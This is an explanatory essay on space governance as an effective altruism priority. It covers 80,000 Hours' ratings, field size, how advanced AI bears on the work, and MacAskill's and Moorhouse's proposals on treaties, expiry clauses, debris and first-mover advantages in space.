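Jordan Stone, who wrote the post, questioned whether space governance belonged in a comparison of causes. Stone described it as a speciality, like international policy, that people can use to work on several problems, such as war between great powers or s-risks. Stone posted the argument as an unfinished draft and admitted that its conclusions contradicted each other. Even so, the argument fits the profile, in which arms control and settlement rules need similar expertise but do good in quite different ways. A single score for both can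 hide that one is more tractable and the other has far higher stakes.

Stone still thought the subject was important and gave David T a list of nearer-term gaps. China, Russia and the United States might clash over sites for bases at the Moon's south pole. Mining companies might accidentally change the orbits of asteroids, and mining on the Moon might destroy the first human footprints there.

### Ratings and staffing

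In June 2022, a forum reference page recorded that 80,000 Hours rated space governance a "potential highest priority area", meaning that closer study might move it to the top. The revised profile rates it "Sometimes recommended" and describes the work as possibly among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but with fewer high-impact opportunities than the organisation's top problems.

The subject has since become more prominent on the organisation's website. 80,000 Hours announced in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (June 2025) that it was adding several challenges that advanced AI could create or worsen. By early 2026, space governance was on *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, and late that year the website's menu placed it under "Emerging priorities", alongside s-risks and the moral status of digital minds. The organisation had decided in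 April 2025 to concentrate on the transition to advanced AI, so the listing probably reflects that decision more than any new evidence that outsiders can change space law.

Not everyone accepts the ranking. One commenter, David T, could not see why an extra person would do more good in space governance than in global health. Another, David Manheim, agreed that space governance was not the highest-impact area but thought that a small share of effective altruists' effort might still do a great deal of good there. In 2026, James Brobin objected to 80,000 Hours highlighting Forethought's work and called the nightwatchman proposal a very fringe idea that builds in many assumptions about the future. The space governance profile, which Brobin thought such work had partly inspired, predates the nightwatchman proposal by more than four years.

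Estimates of how many people work on space governance depend heavily on who is counted. In the profile, 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at 400 to 500 people, including academics, corporate strategists and staff at national and international agencies. Fewer than five people were researching it from a longtermist perspective, together doing perhaps the work of one full-time researcher. In a later, undated comment, Jordan Stone estimated the equivalent of about three people working full-time and mentioned lists of 10 to 15 people.

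One more full-time researcher would increase a group of three by 33%, but a field of 450 by only about 0.2%. The smaller group is the right comparison for questions that only longtermists study, such as what instructions a probe should carry. A new researcher on arms control or debris joins the larger field, and calling the work longtermist does not make it more neglected.

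## Whether advanced AI makes the work pointless or urgent

Adding a researcher to such a small field does little good if AI will soon make the research irrelevant. Critics of long-term space governance give three reasons to expect that it will. First, transformative AI will probably arrive before people settle much of space, so any rule they write now would have to survive that upheaval before it applied to anyone. Second, the upheaval may destroy the governments and treaties meant to enforce the rule. Third, if things go well, people will have an aligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than any human and does what people want. It could redo decades of research on space in very little time.

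A commenter on Moorhouse's May 2022 forum post considered a case in which a self-sustaining settlement on Mars would take 80 years without advanced AI, but superintelligence arrives in 60. If it is misaligned, it may wipe out humanity and end the plans for Mars. If it is aligned, it might make 60 years of preparation obsolete within five years. Work on global health is less exposed to this problem because someone whose life a charity saves today can live for decades before the AI arrives.

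The commenter allowed for exceptions but thought them unlikely. Several countries might each have a powerful AI and fail to cooperate, in which case norms they had agreed on beforehand could help a little. Or people might decide that superintelligence was too dangerous to build and hold off for centuries.

### The replies of 2020 and 2022

Baumann had anticipated the objection in the January 2020 post. He accepted that AI might trigger large-scale settlement, and that laws might not bind powerful AI systems the way they bind people. But he saw a significant chance that existing laws and institutions would stay relevant or set a direct precedent, particularly if the transition was gradual and spread across many actors. That seems reasonable, because governments and companies that adopted AI over several decades would still need property law and treaties, and would probably start from the ones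 they had. The reply is much weaker if one company or country pulls far ahead within a year.

Baumann's case for space governance doesn't require it to matter more than AI. Moorhouse conceded more in 2022, agreeing that basically every scenario in which space matters a great deal this century involves transformative AI, and that solving alignment comes first. He thought "probably not a ton" of early work on space rules would survive the arrival of AI. He was therefore significantly less excited about long-term space governance than about alignment and AI governance, though he still thought it worth mentioning. He made an exception for arms control, because a war over satellites could happen before transformative AI arrives.

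Like Baumann, Moorhouse replied that the same objection would count against many other attempts to improve the future. Another commenter called the objection fully general because it counts against every cause except AI safety. Some longtermists willingly accept that conclusion.

The original commenter then argued that an aligned superintelligence could probably work out how to settle a solar system, and whether doing so would be good according to a particular moral theory, but would not necessarily make powerful people care about the answer. Efforts to change what people value might therefore remain more useful after the transition to advanced AI than detailed plans for governing colonies.

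### MacAskill's case in 2025

In August 2025, William MacAskill treated the same expectation about AI as a reason to hurry. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a short version of one of his essays, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. If it also sped up engineering and manufacturing, expansion into space could begin within decades.

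Energy would not be an obstacle for long. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. The spacecraft would work much like Moorhouse's self-replicating probes and build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. MacAskill's forecast about AI is another reason to expect such spacecraft soon.

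In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill gives two reasons to care about space governance, one of which concerns the solar system. The Sun emits about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so a country that captured a millionth of its output would have about 1,000 times as much energy as Earth receives. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could use unclaimed resources to outgrow everyone else and dominate them without a war.

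The other reason concerns space beyond the solar system, which contains almost all the resources anyone will ever use. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that these will go to whoever grabs them first, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". He thinks this is very unlikely to be the best arrangement but doesn't claim to know a better one. For example, dividing the stars equally among everyone alive would leave open what to do about future generations, digital people, and people who don't want to own a distant star.

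The argument about the solar system is easier to accept, because it doesn't require confidence about what will happen in a million years. Someone who worries that AI could concentrate power on Earth has much the same reason to worry about a company that controls most of the energy near the Sun.

### Delay, triggers and expiry dates

MacAskill would like to delay large-scale settlement and resource extraction. Governments could ban certain uses, require other countries' approval before anyone claims resources, or rely on non-binding agreements and norms. But the country best placed to take the resources would give up the most by waiting. MacAskill thinks the world will probably not choose to delay, and he describes current American policy as very permissive towards private extraction.

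Governments might find it easier to sign an "if-then" agreement, which would come into force only after a specified event. MacAskill suggests using the start of an intelligence explosion as the trigger, or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. Governments could argue for months about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The economic trigger is easier to measure but might leave little time to act. If the space economy doubled every year while the Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% of the Earth's to 100% in less than seven years.

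A third proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire unless governments renew them. They might expire after 20 years, or after a set amount of computation, since AI could make decades of change happen in a much shorter time. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and the resulting agreements took effect four years after that.

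Expiry dates limit the harm from a bad rule, so they answer Moorhouse's worry about premature lock-in. But they suit some rules better than others. If a ban on seizing resources lapses unless everyone renews it, the leading power can wait for it to expire and then seize them.

The most specific proposal is a clause that advocates could add to any new space law or treaty. It would require international agreement before anyone could travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. Alternatively, it could allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks an advocate might get the clause adopted without much pushback, which fits Moorhouse's argument that governments readily concede what they do not yet value. Enforcing it would be harder, because a scientific probe might carry the same robots as a settlement probe, and inspectors would have to judge what its owners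 meant to do with them.

MacAskill says he has not vetted these ideas deeply and expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful. He is more confident that time will be short, with perhaps only a few years between decision-makers realising that wide settlement is coming and the settlement itself. He therefore wants some public discussion to take place beforehand and set the defaults. He also wants to convince the small community of space law experts that AI could transform their subject.

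This partly answers the claim that a superintelligence could redo the research, since good research is not much use if nobody has time to act on it. But in the same essay, MacAskill urges donors to fund research done by AI on big strategic questions once it is good enough, and expects it to be much cheaper and better than human research. By that reasoning, a detailed scheme for dividing up the galaxy can wait, but winning over lawyers or getting a clause into a treaty that governments are negotiating now is harder to postpone.

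### The survival calculation with AI

In the earlier example, a rule with an 80% chance of surviving each decade had a 51% chance of lasting 30 years and an 11% chance of lasting 100. Suppose AI brings expansion forward from 100 years away to 30, but the rule must also survive the AI transition, which it does with probability *q*. The chance that the rule is still in force when expansion begins is 0.8³ × *q*. This is higher than the original 11% (0.8¹⁰) if *q* is greater than 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

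Earlier expansion improves this rule's odds if the rule has more than about a one-in-five chance of surviving the transition. The threshold is higher for more durable rules, because delay reduces their odds less.

| Chance of surviving each decade | Chance of surviving the AI transition needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% |

The comparison assumes that no AI transition happens if expansion takes 100 years. If one happens either way and is equally dangerous to the rule, earlier expansion always gives the rule better odds.

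If the fragile rule has a 25% chance of surviving the transition, it has only about a 13% chance of being in force when expansion begins. Raising its chance of survival to 35% would increase the 13% to 18%, but the people best placed to do that probably work on AI governance, and a less chaotic transition would help with many other things.

The model also leaves out what happens after the transition, when rules might become far more durable. MacAskill describes how two countries could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, to enforce a treaty. They would train an AGI to understand the treaty and aim to uphold it, ensure that all their military and police AIs obeyed the treaty, and keep copies of the original AGI in several places. If later versions drifted, the countries could reload the original and check them against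 it, so the treaty could in principle last indefinitely.

That would meet even Tarsney's demanding threshold, which allows about one nullifying event in 7,400 years. But it depends on solving alignment, and on each country being able to inspect the other's AIs well enough to trust them. An early rule would also have to get into the treaty, and would then be very hard to correct. MacAskill argues for expiry dates partly because of this danger.

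### Whether a first mover could win in space

If one country or company gains control of the world through AI alone, rules about space will matter only if that actor chooses to follow them. The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* therefore treats space governance as important mainly when nobody has won control on Earth. The post's rough guess is that competition on Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future, competition within the solar system about 30%, and interstellar expansion almost none.

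The solar system gets as much as 30% because of Dyson swarms, which are vast collections of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Early panels would power the mining and manufacturing needed to make more, so the swarm would grow faster and faster. In the author's model, the first mover's panel area grows about 80-fold in four years. A rival starting then would need to invest $40 billion to match the first mover's initial $500 million.

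Several commenters were unconvinced. One thought that rivals with the same technology would not wait even a year to start, because they would all be racing to grow. Another suspected that Earth had enough room for growth to decide the winner before anyone needed to expand into space. A third noted that most of the technology does not exist yet, and that the effort to build it would be larger than the Apollo programme and hard to hide. The author accepted that the solar system stage might not matter very much.

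The United States already has a large lead in getting to space. SpaceX made a record 165 orbital launches in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has talked about 10,000 a year. These launches could be used to put AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is stronger and nearly constant. Avi Parrack and Moorhouse estimated in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) that orbital data centres could compete with those on the ground if launch costs fell to around $100 per kilogram.

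In November 2026, Parrack discussed this lead with Tom Davidson, who also works on AI at Forethought. According to the episode notes in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its largest rocket, is flying. They considered whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. Both thought the lead could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even without a space race.

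A lead that large would strengthen Wagner's argument for concentrating on American policy, since one country's rules would cover nearly every launch. It would also leave other countries with little power to enforce a rule the United States decided to break.

*Could space debris block access to outer space* summarises research Moorhouse published in December 2025 on whether a group leaving Earth could stop rivals from following by filling Earth's orbits with debris. The number of launches a rival needs rises steeply with the amount of debris. If a rocket would hit seven pieces on average, and any hit destroys it, a rival needs about 1,000 launches for a better-than-even chance that one gets through. At 15 pieces, the rival needs more than two million.

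Even so, Moorhouse concluded that debris probably could not block access to space except under worst-case assumptions. An attacker would have to launch all the debris before anyone intervened, and rivals could shield their rockets. Debris could still ruin the most useful orbits, and there may be better ways to block launches. One commenter suggested a grid of armed satellites that would shoot rockets as they left the atmosphere.

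### Whether early claims would hold

"Seizers keepers" also depends on whether the first to arrive could defend what they took. MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their owners could keep them indefinitely, so the first allocation would matter enormously.

In a June 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin presented AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a hypothetical war between two neighbouring galaxies whose inhabitants have reached the limits of technology. An attacker 2.5 million light years away would aim lasers using information 2.5 million years old, and the beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Missiles could steer towards their targets, but at 90% of the speed of light they might give the defenders 250,000 years of warning, and a small push would make them miss. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a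 galaxy first will probably keep it.

This analysis assumes that the defenders have spread across their galaxy and prepared for war. Wiblin stresses that a civilisation clustered around a few planets or a single star would be extremely vulnerable, and new colonies would start out that way. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* makes a similar point about individual stars. The first settlers might arrive only a few years before their rivals, and the attacker would have the advantage for perhaps 20 years. Defence would take several times fewer resources than attack only after the settlers had built a Dyson swarm.

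The "seizers keepers" prediction, that the first to arrive will keep everything, therefore looks weaker, at least if several groups set out at about the same time. They might fight over each star until somebody had built strong defences. That possibility gives them a better reason to agree on a division before they leave.

### Moorhouse's position in 2026

In April 2026, Moorhouse answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum about Forethought's work. A questioner named James raised four doubts about space governance: the lack of new treaties suggested that progress was very hard; global treaties would not matter if a great power gained a decisive advantage; states or companies could easily override any law later; and a newcomer probably had little chance of reaching a position of influence.

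Moorhouse agreed that people should not expect binding treaties to hold, and said the central case for working on space did not depend on them. In May 2022 he had still hoped for a major new treaty. He now argued that orbital data centres might affect the development of AGI, and that satellites that monitor the Earth matter for peace and security. He added that most physical resources are in space, and that with advanced AI, expansion could take decades rather than centuries or millennia. He also said that some policy options did not involve international treaties. He did not name any in this answer, but in his work on debris he had recommended more thorough inspection of what rockets carry, which a national regulator could require on its own.

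This answers the doubts about treaties fairly well. It is less useful against a power that already has a decisive advantage, since such a power could ignore its own regulators as easily as a treaty. MacAskill's proposals are meant to work before anyone has such an advantage. Moorhouse also did not explain how a newcomer would gain influence.

He added that longtermism is rarely the deciding factor in what he thinks Forethought should work on, because Forethought's topics could matter enormously within our lifetimes. Forethought was running a research programme on space at the time, but Moorhouse said he did not think space governance "should be the next big cause" in effective altruism.
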